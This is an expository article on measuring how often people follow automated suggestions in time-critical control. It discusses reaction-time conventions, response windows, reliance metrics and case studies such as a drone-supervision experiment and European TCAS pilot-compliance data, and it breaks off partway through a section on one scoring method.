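# How often people follow automated advice in time-critical control, and how to measure it when reaction times are unknown

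## What does it mean to follow a suggestion, and why is it hard to tell?

Automated systems advise people who have only seconds to act. Equipment on an airliner tells the pilots to climb to avoid another aircraft, and a car's computer warns the driver to brake. Whether the system uses fixed rules or machine learning, the person stays in control and can ignore the advice. Designers and safety investigators want to know how often people follow it, but they usually have little more than a timestamped log of the system's messages and the person's later actions.

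Suppose someone is steering a drone by remote control. A voice assistant says "shift left", and 1.4 seconds later the log shows a move to the left. The advice may have caused the move, or the operator may have seen an obstacle on the right and begun to react before the assistant spoke. Marc Green writes in *Driver Reaction Time* that drivers who see a car coming from the right have an overwhelming tendency to steer left. Good advice and reflex often lead to the same move, and when they do, the log entry is the same whichever one caused it.

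A *suggestion* is any message from an automated system that tells a person which action to take now; other writers call it an advisory, an alert or a recommendation. A *matching action* is an action that agrees with the suggestion, whether or not the suggestion caused it. The *following rate* is the share of suggestions that a study scores as followed under its own rule. The rule usually counts a matching action only if it falls within a *response window*, between a minimum and a maximum delay after the suggestion. The maximum delay is the *latency threshold*. The drone's move to the left is a matching action, but whether the operator followed the assistant, in the everyday sense, depends on what the operator would have done without the suggestion. Researchers can sometimes estimate how often people would have taken the matching action anyway across many cases, which is the *background match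 rate*, but they can rarely tell for a single case.

### Where the seconds go

In time-critical control the situation goes on changing while the person decides, and an action that comes too late is worth nothing. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, expressed the falling value of late action in a formula. They had built software for the flight engineers who watched the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from the ground, and they wrote the expected value of taking action A at time t as

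EU(A, t) = Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | E) · u(A, Hⱼ, t)

Here the Hⱼ are the states the system might be in (which fault, if any), p(Hⱼ | E) is the probability of each state given the sensor readings E, and u is the value of taking that action in that state at time t. The decision is time-critical because u depends on t. An engineer who noticed trouble during a critical engine burn could let the burn continue, halt it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, while halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean, and the odds changed during the burn. The best action can therefore change within seconds. An operator who shifts left three seconds after the suggestion has done what it said, but has made a mistake if the gap on the left has closed by then.

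The delay between a suggestion and a visible result has several parts, starting with the message itself. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) models spoken suggestions such as "Shift right, car merging from the left side". At about 0.3 seconds a word, those eight words take 2.4 seconds to speak, but the driver can act on the first two, which are understood at about 0.6 seconds. A reaction delay follows, and then a period in which the driver keeps up the instructed action before going back to driving as before. The drivers are simulated, and a language model estimated how much of each message a listener would have understood after each word. The paper leaves the comparison with real listeners to later research, so its model is useful for showing where delays occur but much less useful for estimating how long they last. The model also shows a problem with measuring reaction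 time from the end of a message, because a driver who starts to move 1.4 seconds into this one would have a reaction time of minus one second.

Green gives rough figures, from studies of braking in daylight, for how long drivers take to respond. The driver first needs time for mental processing, which means detecting a signal, recognizing it, grasping the situation and picking a response. Then the foot moves, and then the brakes engage. An alert driver who expects to brake needs about 0.7 seconds, of which 0.5 is mental processing and 0.2 is movement. A driver reacting to the brake lights of the car ahead needs about 1.25 seconds, and a driver surprised by a car from the side needs about 1.5 seconds. In an emergency, the brakes take perhaps another 0.3 seconds to engage.

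These numbers make the 1.4 seconds harder to interpret, if anything. "Shift left" takes about 0.6 seconds to say. If the clock started at the first word, 0.8 seconds remain, which is ample for an alert person but too short for a surprised one. But the log may record when the drone moved, not when the operator's hand did. If the drone takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the operator had only half a second. That is less than Green's best case for braking, so the operator most likely began to decide before the assistant had finished speaking. However, hands are quicker than feet. The few studies of steering found responses 0.15 to 0.3 seconds faster than braking, which makes half a second possible.

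Green's page now opens with a warning against using the figures this way, because no standard reaction time exists and investigators often cannot know when to start timing. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for traffic-safety practitioners, gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for drivers, depending on the situation. Studies also stop timing at different points. According to Green, most stop when the foot touches the brake pedal, but *Osteoarthritis of the knee or hip significantly impairs driving ability*, a survey that adapts Green's scheme, also counts the pedal's travel as part of the movement. For reading logs, the most useful definition of *reaction time* is the time from the moment a suggestion can be understood to the start of the person's response, which excludes both the delivery of the message and the lag of the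 machine. Even the start of the response comes after the decision, because electrical activity in the muscles precedes any movement that an instrument on the controls could detect.

A log that shows no matching action is also hard to interpret. *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw's review for NASA of 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014, sorts alerting failures into five phases: detection, understanding, action selection, prioritization and execution. The log can look the same whether a crew never noticed an alert or understood it but dealt with something more urgent first, and in neither case did the crew reject the advice.

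### Agreement, influence, trust and appropriate use

When a person's action matches the system's advice, the two agree, but the advice influenced the person only if they would otherwise have acted differently or later. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that researchers used separate measures for agreement and influence. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction, the only one of the two that bears on influence, is the share of decisions in which people change their first choice after seeing the AI's.

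Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the condition into their definition. Their reliance level is

γ = Pr[ a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ ]

where a is the final decision, yᴬᴵ the AI's recommendation and yᴴ the person's own judgement before seeing it. The vertical bar restricts the count to disagreements. When the person had already reached the AI's answer, γ has no value at all. For the drone operator this means that nobody can say whether the move to the left belongs in the calculation, let alone on which side.

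Trust is an attitude, and people can act against it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they have little trust in. This must be common when there is no time to check the advice, and it is a reason not to use a trust questionnaire in place of a record of behaviour.

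People use advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and refuse it if it is wrong. The rate of following alone doesn't measure this, because someone who follows all advice also follows the wrong advice. Guo and colleagues also found a contradiction in how researchers apply this standard. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the person followed its advice too little. But in several experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like following too much.

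They address this by splitting the loss into two parts. Let R be the best average payoff that a perfectly rational chooser could get by picking, case by case, between the person's judgement and the AI's. Let Rᵐ be the best that this chooser could get if it had to side with the AI in exactly as many disagreements as the real person did, and let B be the real person's payoff. Then R − Rᵐ is the loss from following too often or too seldom, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following on the wrong occasions. A person who follows the right share of suggestions can still lose a good deal by following the wrong ones.

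### Acting on an alarm and acting on silence

Many automated systems are silent most of the time, and people respond to the silence as well as to the alarms. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students look for signals with the help of a warning light in a task that resembled running a production plant. The results suggested that trust in a warning system may have two separate dimensions. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, made the distinction part of a general framework, in which compliance means acting when the alarm sounds and reliance means neither acting nor taking precautions while it is silent.

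Meyer's terms conflict with those used in research on AI advice, where "reliance" normally means accepting a recommendation, which is close to what Meyer calls *compliance*. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a finding about what people do when an alarm is silent for one about what they do when it sounds. The rate at which people follow suggestions covers only what they do after a suggestion appears, so it is closer to compliance than to reliance in Meyer's sense.

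Reliance in Meyer's sense has no reaction time to measure, because neither the alert's silence nor the operator's inaction begins with a distinct event. Researchers have to measure it indirectly. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots hold a cursor on target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while a display in the corner of the screen showed nearby traffic and an imperfect alert warned of conflicts. When a conflict arose, the experimenters could time the pilot's click on the other aircraft. For the quiet periods they used joystick performance, reasoning that a pilot who counts on the alert need not keep checking the traffic and can steer better. When they made the alert more prone to false alarms and less prone to misses, compliance fell and joystick performance improved. More reliance would explain the improvement,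 but so might a habit of ignoring alarms, which also leaves more attention for steering, and joystick performance alone is not enough to tell which was responsible.

Some suggestions present the same difficulty even though a sound announces them. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a rule-based system on airliners, issues *resolution advisories*, which are instructions to climb, descend, level off, or keep or limit vertical speed. The crew must obey them within seconds. A crew told to keep its present vertical speed obeys by changing nothing, so there is no response to time, even though the advisory has a clear start.

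### Deciding first, then revising

A good way to separate influence from agreement in the laboratory is to record a person's own decision before showing the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people online to judge from symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant gave an estimate, saw the AI's answer and could then revise. The scoring method, taken from Schemmer and colleagues, uses only cases in which either the participant's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that the person changes to match correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice. Both equal 1 for someone who always ends up with the right answer in these cases. The method excludes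 cases of initial agreement because no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) also counts only initial disagreements, but it reports the failures. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations to which people switch, and *under-reliance* is the share of correct ones to which they do not. Other studies use the same two terms but ignore the first decision. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies by naming into what they call the traditional view (ten studies), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two).

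| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
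| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |

The table lists switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one as "appropriate reliance" in one column and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The top row is more troubling because the traditional view attributes over-reliance to someone who was already wrong before the AI gave any advice, which mistakes agreement for influence. Terms also vary within a single school. Von Felten and colleagues use "over-reliance" for what the table lists as "incorrect AI reliance". Two studies that both report "over-reliance" may therefore have counted different events.

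In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided first and revised later. That method does not carry over to tasks that allow only seconds to decide. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume access to the person's own prediction from before the advice, and in their worked example participants go through 20 court cases alone and then the same 20 with an AI. A defendant's file stays the same between the two readings, but a gap in traffic would change, so the second decision would answer a different problem from the first. In control tasks, the first decision is also an action. Once the operator has pushed the stick, the drone has moved, and advice held back until then arrives too late. An experimenter could freeze a simulator and ask what the person intends to do, but the pause would remove the time pressure that the experiment was meant to study.

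In the remaining arrangement, which Raees and Papangelis call concurrent, people see the task and the advice together and decide once. Only four of their studies used it, some alongside the two-step method. Almost every log from a cockpit or a car has this form, so it contains no decision made before the advice to compare with the action.

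## How can following be read from a log of actions?

Without an earlier decision to compare with the action, analysts rely on timing instead. They score a suggestion as followed if a matching action falls within the response window, which starts when the suggestion is made. This is the *response-window heuristic*. Researchers use much the same method to judge from radar recordings whether airline crews obeyed a resolution advisory.

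The analyst still has many choices to make, and an invented log shows how much they can matter. Suppose the drone operator hears ten suggestions to shift left or right. Seven times the drone makes a matching move, starting 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.3 and 3.5 seconds after the assistant begins to speak. In the other three cases, the drone was already moving the suggested way in one, the operator moved it the opposite way in another, and nothing happened in the third. The table scores this log under three rules. Two of the rules use 0.3 seconds, which is a guess at the least time anyone needs to hear a word and act on it.

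| What the log shows | Any match up to 2 s | Match from 0.3 to 2 s | Match from 0.3 to 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| match at 0.1 s | followed | dropped | dropped |
| match at 0.6 s | followed | followed | followed |
| match at 0.8 s | followed | followed | followed |
| match at 1.1 s | followed | followed | followed |
| match at 1.4 s | followed | followed | followed |
| match at 2.3 s | not followed | not followed | followed |
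| match at 3.5 s | not followed | not followed | followed |
| match already under way | followed | dropped | dropped |
| opposite move | not followed | not followed | not followed |
| no move | not followed | not followed | not followed |
| **Following rate** | **6 of 10** | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

The operator's actions are the same in every column, but the following rate is 60%, 50% or 75%. Two of the columns show six suggestions followed, but not the same six. When any match up to 2 seconds counts, the six include the move at 0.1 seconds and the one already under way. With the 4-second limit, they include the moves at 2.3 and 3.5 seconds instead.

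The doubtful cases also affect the denominator. An analyst could defend keeping the two dropped suggestions, scoring them as not followed, and using the 2-second limit, which gives 4 of 10 (40%). Another could defend counting both as followed and allowing 4 seconds, which gives 8 of 10 (80%).

### Starting and stopping the clock

With a spoken suggestion, the clock can start at the beginning of the message, at the first word that tells the person what to do, or at the end. Starting at the end shortens every delay in the invented log by 0.6 seconds, the time needed to say "shift left". The matching moves now come at −0.5, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.7 and 2.9 seconds. If the analyst keeps the window of 0.3 to 2 seconds, three moves are too early and are excluded, along with the one already under way. The operator followed three of the six remaining suggestions, so the rate is 50% again. However, it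 no longer counts the moves originally timed at 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and it now counts the one at 2.3 seconds, so the choice of starting point can affect which moves count as following even when the rate stays the same.

The choice of starting point can also change what a researcher concludes about the messages. *Temporal Preparation for Speaking in Question-Answer Sequences* timed people's spoken answers to questions from several starting points. Answers to longer questions took longer when timed from the beginning of the question. When they were timed from the beginning of the last word, the length of what came before that word made no significant difference. Answers were faster after a longer lead-up when timed from the last word's "uniqueness point", where a listener has heard enough to know which word it is. The researchers concluded that none of these moments was the only cue people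 used to start speaking.

Timing from the end of a message also produces negative reaction times in practice. *Automated Measurement of Speech Recognition, Reaction Time, and Speech Rate* timed listeners' spoken responses from the end of each sentence, and some listeners began before the sentence was over. The researchers recorded these delays as zero when they measured by hand, while their speech-recognition software gave values down to −0.12 seconds. Earlier work had found that people need at least 0.3 seconds from the start of a word to respond to it, and the words in this study lasted about 0.45 seconds on average, so the researchers took −0.15 seconds as the earliest plausible delay. By the same reasoning, some of the early moves in the drone log would count as plausible responses. An analyst who must time from the end of a message can start the response window before the message ends.

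Timing responses from the word that matters avoids most of this, if the log contains the timing of each word. *Development and Evaluation of a Realistic Audio-Visual Multi-Talker Speech Comprehension Test* timed responses this way for listeners who pressed a button when they heard a target word in a conversation. For a suggestion, though, the word that matters may depend on the listener. A driver who hears "attention please" knows something is wrong and may act before the system says what to do. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, an automated car gave that warning first and said "take over please" 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later. If a driver took the wheel one second after the second message, the response time would be 1 second measured from that message, but 4 to 10 seconds measured from the first.

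The analyst must also decide which event marks the end of the response time. In a driving simulator, *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) recorded when drivers released the accelerator after a warning and when they first pressed the brake. The two steps together took 0.49 seconds on average, but the average time to maximum deceleration was 1.75 seconds. With a latency threshold of 1 second, the same driver might count as following the warning in a study with pedal data but not in one that had only the car's speed.

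### The earliest and latest delays

An action that comes too soon after a suggestion must have another cause, and the minimum delay for a response depends on what the person has to take in. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands*, a study of drivers using in-car systems, discarded responses to simple signals that came in under 0.1 seconds as impossible or inadvertent. *From beeps to streets* set the minimum at 0.2 seconds for tones. For speech, several researchers have used 0.3 seconds, which seems a reasonable minimum for a single word. If the first useful word comes late in a suggestion, the minimum should be longer, unless the delay is measured from that word.

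The latency threshold is harder to justify, because no physical limit stops people from responding late. Researchers usually look at the response times and set the threshold where responses become rare. In *Similar EEG Activity Patterns During Experimentally-Induced Auditory Illusions and Veridical Perceptions*, participants responded to speech sounds in a continuous session with no fixed period for answering, so the researchers had to work out which responses belonged to which sounds. They plotted all the delays, smoothed the curve and chose a window of 0.3 to 1.8 seconds. They reasoned that because participants had been told to respond promptly, a very late response probably had some other cause. The speech comprehension test began with a limit of 3 seconds, and its researchers narrowed the window to 0.3 to 2 seconds after looking at the response times of all 30 participants.

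This is sensible when people have one reason to press a button. An operator in a control task has many reasons to move, so the plot of delays includes moves the operator would have made without the suggestion, and a window drawn around the plot will count those too. Participants in a laboratory have also usually agreed to respond as fast as they can, whereas a pilot may spend two seconds checking a suggestion before obeying it. The pilot has followed the suggestion in the everyday sense, but the delay falls in the tail of the curve, where the window may miss it.

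Thresholds also vary with what else people are doing. *From beeps to streets* allowed participants 1 second to respond to a tone but 2 seconds to respond to a church bell in a street recording. The bell was harder to pick out, and participants were transcribing at the time, so they could not rest a hand on the response key. Control tasks usually keep the hands busy too, so a threshold taken from a button-pressing experiment may be too short.

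A late response doesn't have to count as a miss. The study of auditory illusions scored a miss only if no response came within 3.6 seconds, so a response at 2.5 seconds was neither a hit nor a miss. In the driving study, any response after 2.5 seconds was a miss. That seems right for advice about a gap in traffic, because the gap may have closed by then. But a late response still shows that the person heard the advice and tried to comply, so an analyst measuring willingness to follow advice would want to keep it separate from no response.

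A window can also end with an event. Li (2018), in *Process Discovery of Operator Actions in Response to Alarms in Industrial Facilities*, split the logs of an industrial pipeline into episodes, each running from an alarm until the reading returned to normal. Such a window lasts as long as the problem, which suits plants where some faults take minutes to fix. However, the reading can return to normal for reasons unrelated to the operator, and the window then still includes whatever the operator did in the meantime.

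### Deciding what counts as a match

To tell from a log whether a driver followed a spoken direction, we need to know what the direction meant. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a voice in a partly automated car said "Left" or "Right" to mean the free lane in one drive and the side of the hazard in another. A driver who heard "Left" and steered left followed the advice in the first drive but steered towards the danger in the second. In a third version the voice said only "Look", and the matching action was a glance, which a log of steering and pedals would not record.

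The analyst also needs a rule for how large an action must be to count. If the drone drifts ten centimetres to the left, the analyst has to decide whether to treat that as a small shift or as an unsteady hand on the stick. Definitions differ even in research on ordinary driving, where people have measured the same things for decades. A notice on CPS-VO, a website for researchers of computer-controlled physical systems, mentions 11 alternative definitions of a lane departure in a standard from the engineering body SAE. It recommends that a paper name the one it used, for example "option D". SAE's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) exists so that researchers can compare their results. The response-window heuristic would also benefit from standard, named definitions, since "followed within 2 seconds" leaves out most of the choices that produced the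 number.

Several actions may also match the same suggestion. In *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues give the example of a tank in which the liquid has risen too high. The operator can open the valve at the bottom, slow or stop the pump, or raise the alarm limit. All three clear the alarm, but only the first two lower the liquid. An alarm of this kind is not strictly a suggestion, because it indicates a problem and leaves the choice of action to the operator. The analyst then has no instruction to compare the action with and must work out from the log which actions go with which alarms.

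Hu and colleagues did this by looking at the order of events. Their basic measure of how strongly event A leads to event B is

(|A > B| − |B > A|) / (|A > B| + |B > A| + 1)

where |A > B| is the number of times that B comes directly after A in the log, and |B > A| is the number of times that A comes directly after B. If operators opened a valve straight after an alarm nine times, and the alarm never came straight after the valve opened, the measure is 9/10, or 0.9. With 20 cases in that order and two in reverse, it falls to 18/23, or about 0.78. A variant counts B anywhere after A within a window of chosen size. In a log of 13,917 events from a real plant, the researchers kept only the links that scored at least 0.9. They warn that strict thresholds give incomplete results and that lenient ones let in unwanted relationships.

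The links included operators opening a valve after a low reading, and one operator changing the alarm limits, which cleared two more serious alarms about the same reading. In another case, an operator's command to close a valve had set off the alarm. The order of events helped show this because the command came before the alarm. But the measure describes a habit over a whole log. A high value means that operators usually open the valve after the low-reading alarm, but it does not establish that the alarm prompted the operator on any one occasion.

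Hu and colleagues also point out that logs omit much of what operators do. A control system records someone opening a valve, but not someone phoning a colleague, reading the manual or thinking.

### Actions already under way and suggestions that overlap

If someone is already taking the suggested action when the suggestion arrives, the timing cannot show whether the suggestion had any effect. Researchers usually drop such cases. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, a simulator study of braking behind another car, excluded one of 576 trials because the driver was already braking when the car ahead began to slow down. That decision was easy because the experimenters controlled when the car slowed and could avoid giving drivers a reason to brake beforehand. An assistant that gives good advice will speak when there is a visible reason to act,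 so its users will often have started already. Dropping those cases may remove a large part of the log, and the remaining cases will more often be ones in which the person was slow or had noticed nothing.

A person who continues a turn after hearing "keep turning" may have been about to stop, in which case the suggestion changed what happened. If the log is detailed enough, an analyst can look for a change within the action, such as a tighter turn or a brake pedal pressed further, and restart the timing from that change. Otherwise, it seems best to report separately how many suggestions matched an action already under way, so that readers can calculate the rate with or without them.

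Suggestions can also come so close together that their windows overlap. Li quotes industry figures of 1,080 to 2,100 alarms an hour at the busiest times in oil and gas, petrochemical and power control rooms. At 2,100 an hour, a new alarm arrives every 1.7 seconds on average, so with a 2-second window, one action will routinely fall inside two windows.

*Variable rather than extreme slow reaction times distinguish brain states* describes a way to match ambiguous actions to the events that prompted them. Participants watched images that blended gradually into one another and pressed a key for each image except targets of a certain kind. The researchers first assigned every key press that clearly belonged to one image. If a doubtful press fell between two images and only one still lacked a response, they assigned it to that one. If both lacked a response, they assigned it to the nearer image,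 unless one was a target that called for no press, in which case they assigned it to the other. When several presses could belong to the same image, they counted the fastest. They designed these rules to credit participants with as many correct responses as possible, which had little effect on the results because fewer than 5% of trials were doubtful. In a control log where advice and actions come close together, the same rules would inflate the measured rate of following.

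Replacement is harder to score than overlap, because the new suggestion may contradict the old one. The assistant that Hsu and colleagues designed can continue a message, cut it short or replace it while it is still speaking. Suppose it says "shift left", replaces this with "hold position" one second later, and the operator moves left 0.2 seconds after that. The move contradicts "hold position", but no one could have reacted to that message so quickly. A fair rule would keep the window for the old suggestion open until the earliest delay for a reaction to the new one has passed, and so count the move as following "shift left". If the operator doesn't move, the analyst should probably exclude the old suggestion, because the operator had too little time to follow it.

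### DroneWorld: clicking on what the voice mentions

A recent experiment with spoken alerts shows how these choices affect real data. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether people can understand an alert that leaves some information out. In a simulation called DroneWorld, 114 people recruited online each supervised four delivery drones. The screen showed 24 numbers, six for each drone, such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and participants had to click on any that crossed a critical threshold. The screen did not highlight these numbers, so participants had to notice them on their own or hear about them from a voice assistant.

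Each participant worked through 20 scenes of about 17 seconds, with three or four problems in each. A briefing beforehand covered most of the coming problems in half of the scenes and only a few in the other half. For 56 participants, the assistant was a rule-based baseline that announced problems in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order they arose. It had time for two alerts per scene and filled any leftover time with a beep. The other 58 had a planner that used a probabilistic model of the listener's knowledge to choose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. If the briefing had covered drone 3's battery, the planner might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to mention another problem. The researchers fixed both assistants' alert schedules in advance, so neither assistant reacted to participants' clicks. The alerts only named problems, but they worked as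 suggestions because the only thing to do about a problem was to click on it.

Over 2,218 trials, participants caught 85.8% of the problems with the planner and 78.5% with the baseline. Most of the advantage came from scenes with little briefing, where they caught 86.0% with the planner and 74.5% with the baseline. With a fuller briefing, they caught 85.7% and 82.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had instead predicted that well-briefed participants would gain most from the planner.

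These percentages are detection rates, and they include problems that the assistant never mentioned, so they don't measure following. The baseline mentioned none of the 332 problems that arose late in a scene, but participants clicked on 47.3% of them. The planner mentioned 83.2% of the late problems, and participants caught 89.5%. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their planner differed from the baseline in what it mentioned, when it spoke and how much it said, so the result cannot be attributed to the shorter alerts alone.

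The measure closest to a following rate is resolution, which was compared within the planner's group because the baseline's alerts were all fully specified. An alert counted as resolved if the participant clicked on a critical number that fitted it by the end of the scene. Participants resolved 97.9% of the fully specified alerts (1,523 of 1,555) and 95.3% of the underspecified ones (1,103 of 1,157). They were not guessing, since their first click after an underspecified alert was right 92.7% of the time, while someone using only the literal words would have been right 29.0% of the time.

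Both rates are very high, partly because the scoring rule has no latency threshold, so a click ten seconds after an alert counted the same as a click one second after it. The time available also varied. An alert at the start of a scene left almost 16 seconds for a click, and one that began in the sixth of the seven periods left about 4.5 seconds. A third of the planner's underspecified alerts began that late, but full alerts were too long to start after the fifth period. Some of the small gap between 97.9% and 95.3% may therefore come from the shorter time allowed. However, the match rule favoured the underspecified alerts, because "battery low" could fit two or three drones at once and a click on any of them was enough. When an alert fitted two problems, participants caught both in 70% of cases.

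The participants also had little reason to ignore the voice, because its alerts were always true and clicking was their whole job. Unlike a pilot, who has to give up whatever the aircraft was doing to obey an instruction to climb, participants in DroneWorld gave up nothing comparable when they followed an alert.

Timing responses from a different point can reverse a finding, as the study's results show. Participants reached a correct click about 520 milliseconds sooner with underspecified alerts than with full ones when timed from the start of the alert, but about 620 milliseconds later when the same clicks were timed from its end. Full alerts lasted 2,845 milliseconds on average and underspecified ones 1,697, so timing from the end takes 1,148 milliseconds more off the delays for full alerts. This turns the lead of 520 milliseconds into a lag of about 628, close to the measured 620.

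People needed extra time to infer what the shorter alert omitted, and this delay shows up when reaction time is measured from the end of the alert. But they still acted earlier because the shorter alert ended sooner, and in an emergency the time that matters usually runs from when the assistant starts to speak. If the researchers had set a tight latency threshold, the choice between timing from the start or the end of the alert could have determined which kind of alert people seemed to follow more often.

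Among the alerts that participants resolved after the voice had begun, they clicked before it had finished in 26.3% of underspecified cases and 29.5% of full ones. An analyst who measured delays from the end of the message and accepted only positive values would also have discarded these responses, which were the fastest and made up more than a quarter of the total.

The most important figure for reading logs is the share of alerts that named a problem the participant had already clicked on, because in those cases the log contains a correct click that the alert cannot have caused. This share was 24.5% for the baseline's alerts and 6.2% for the planner's full alerts. The baseline raised problems in the order they arose, so its alerts were often about problems that the briefing had covered and the participant had already found.

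Das and colleagues preregistered a plan to drop these redundant alerts when scoring resolution. In the paper they kept them, and they report that dropping them leads to the same conclusion. Their counts allow a rough check of the effect. Participants resolved 1,103 underspecified alerts but only 820 after the voice had begun, which suggests that they had clicked beforehand in 283 cases. For full alerts the counts are 1,523 and 1,430, a difference of 93. Without those cases, the resolution rate for full alerts hardly changes, at 97.8% (1,430 of 1,462), but the rate for underspecified alerts falls to 93.8% (820 of 874). The gap grows from 2.6 percentage points to 4.0. The planner tended to shorten alerts about problems that the briefing had covered, and participants were most likely to have found those problems for themselves.

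## How much does the result depend on the time allowed?

DroneWorld had no latency threshold, so its results cannot show how much difference one makes. Aviation provides a better test because EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has scored the same set of pilot responses to TCAS at several moments and under two sets of rules. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the crowded airspace of western and central Europe. Eight seconds after a resolution advisory, 38% of pilots counted as having followed it under the first set of rules and 55% under the second. Including partial responses, the figure is 85%.

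### What the crew hears and what the radar records

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes how it alerts the crew. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that report altitude. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for that aircraft and get ready. A resolution advisory usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. A voice says "climb, climb" or "level off, level off", and the vertical speed display shows the speeds to avoid in red and the speeds to fly in green.

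If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to avoid sending both the same way. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, reverse or weaken its advice until it announces "clear of conflict". Pilots must follow this advice even if a controller has told them something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

International standards assume that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and then changes vertical speed at 0.25g. A climb or descend advisory normally requires a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, and reaching that from level flight at 0.25g takes 3.1 seconds. A pilot who starts responding after the full 5 seconds and then accelerates at the assumed rate therefore reaches the required vertical speed 8.1 seconds after the advisory.

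The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and were made before traffic fell during the pandemic, according to Drozdowski's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2021), a volume of statistics from the same data. They contain 1,256 first advisories, of which 1,176 lasted at least 8 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski left out the shorter ones because the pilots might not have had time to respond. Another 144 could not be scored because they only limited vertical speed and the radio messages did not include the limit. That left 1,032: 759 instructions to level off, 148 to climb, 122 to descend and 3 to maintain vertical speed.

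Level-off advisories are so common because TCAS has no information about where a crew intends to level off. Controllers keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a crew may climb quickly towards one level while another aircraft flies at the next. TCAS then projects the climb onwards and predicts a collision, although many of these crews were about to level off anyway.

The radar data could not show exactly when an advisory began, because the tracking software updated every 4 seconds and the messages that reported advisories had no timestamp. An advisory could have begun at any point in the 4 seconds before it appeared. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), a magazine article about the study's first edition, puts the delay at up to 3 seconds, so "8 seconds" could be as much as 11. At 0.25g, vertical speed changes by about 483 feet per minute every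 second. In 3 seconds it changes by 1,448 feet per minute, which is the whole change expected under the standard by the 8-second mark. This error gives pilots extra time and so makes their compliance look better than it was. The tracking software also lagged behind real changes in vertical speed, which made pilots look slower, though the researchers filtered the data to reduce this.

### Method A: a fixed requirement

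Method A, the older of the two scoring rules in the guidance, compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a chosen moment with a fixed range. A climb advisory counts as followed if the aircraft is climbing at 1,201 to 2,200 feet per minute. A slower climb counts as too weak, a faster one as excessive, and any descent as opposite. The table shows the results for first advisories.

| Method A | At 8 s | At 12 s | At 16 s |
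|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories scored | 1,032 | 875 | 706 |
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The share of advisories that pilots follow appears to rise by 17 percentage points when they have four more seconds. However, the later columns include only advisories that were still in force, so the rates cover different sets of events. By 12 seconds, 157 of the original 1,032 advisories had ended. The 12-second rate for all 1,032 would be 47% if pilots had followed none of those 157, and 62% if they had followed them all.

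The mix of advisories also changed. Climb and descend advisories, which pilots followed least often, tended to be short, so they made up 26% of the cases at 8 seconds but only 11% at 16 seconds. If the mix had stayed as it was at 8 seconds and each type had kept its observed rate, the overall rate would have been about 53% at 12 seconds and 52% at 16 seconds. The small rise after 12 seconds therefore comes from the change in mix.

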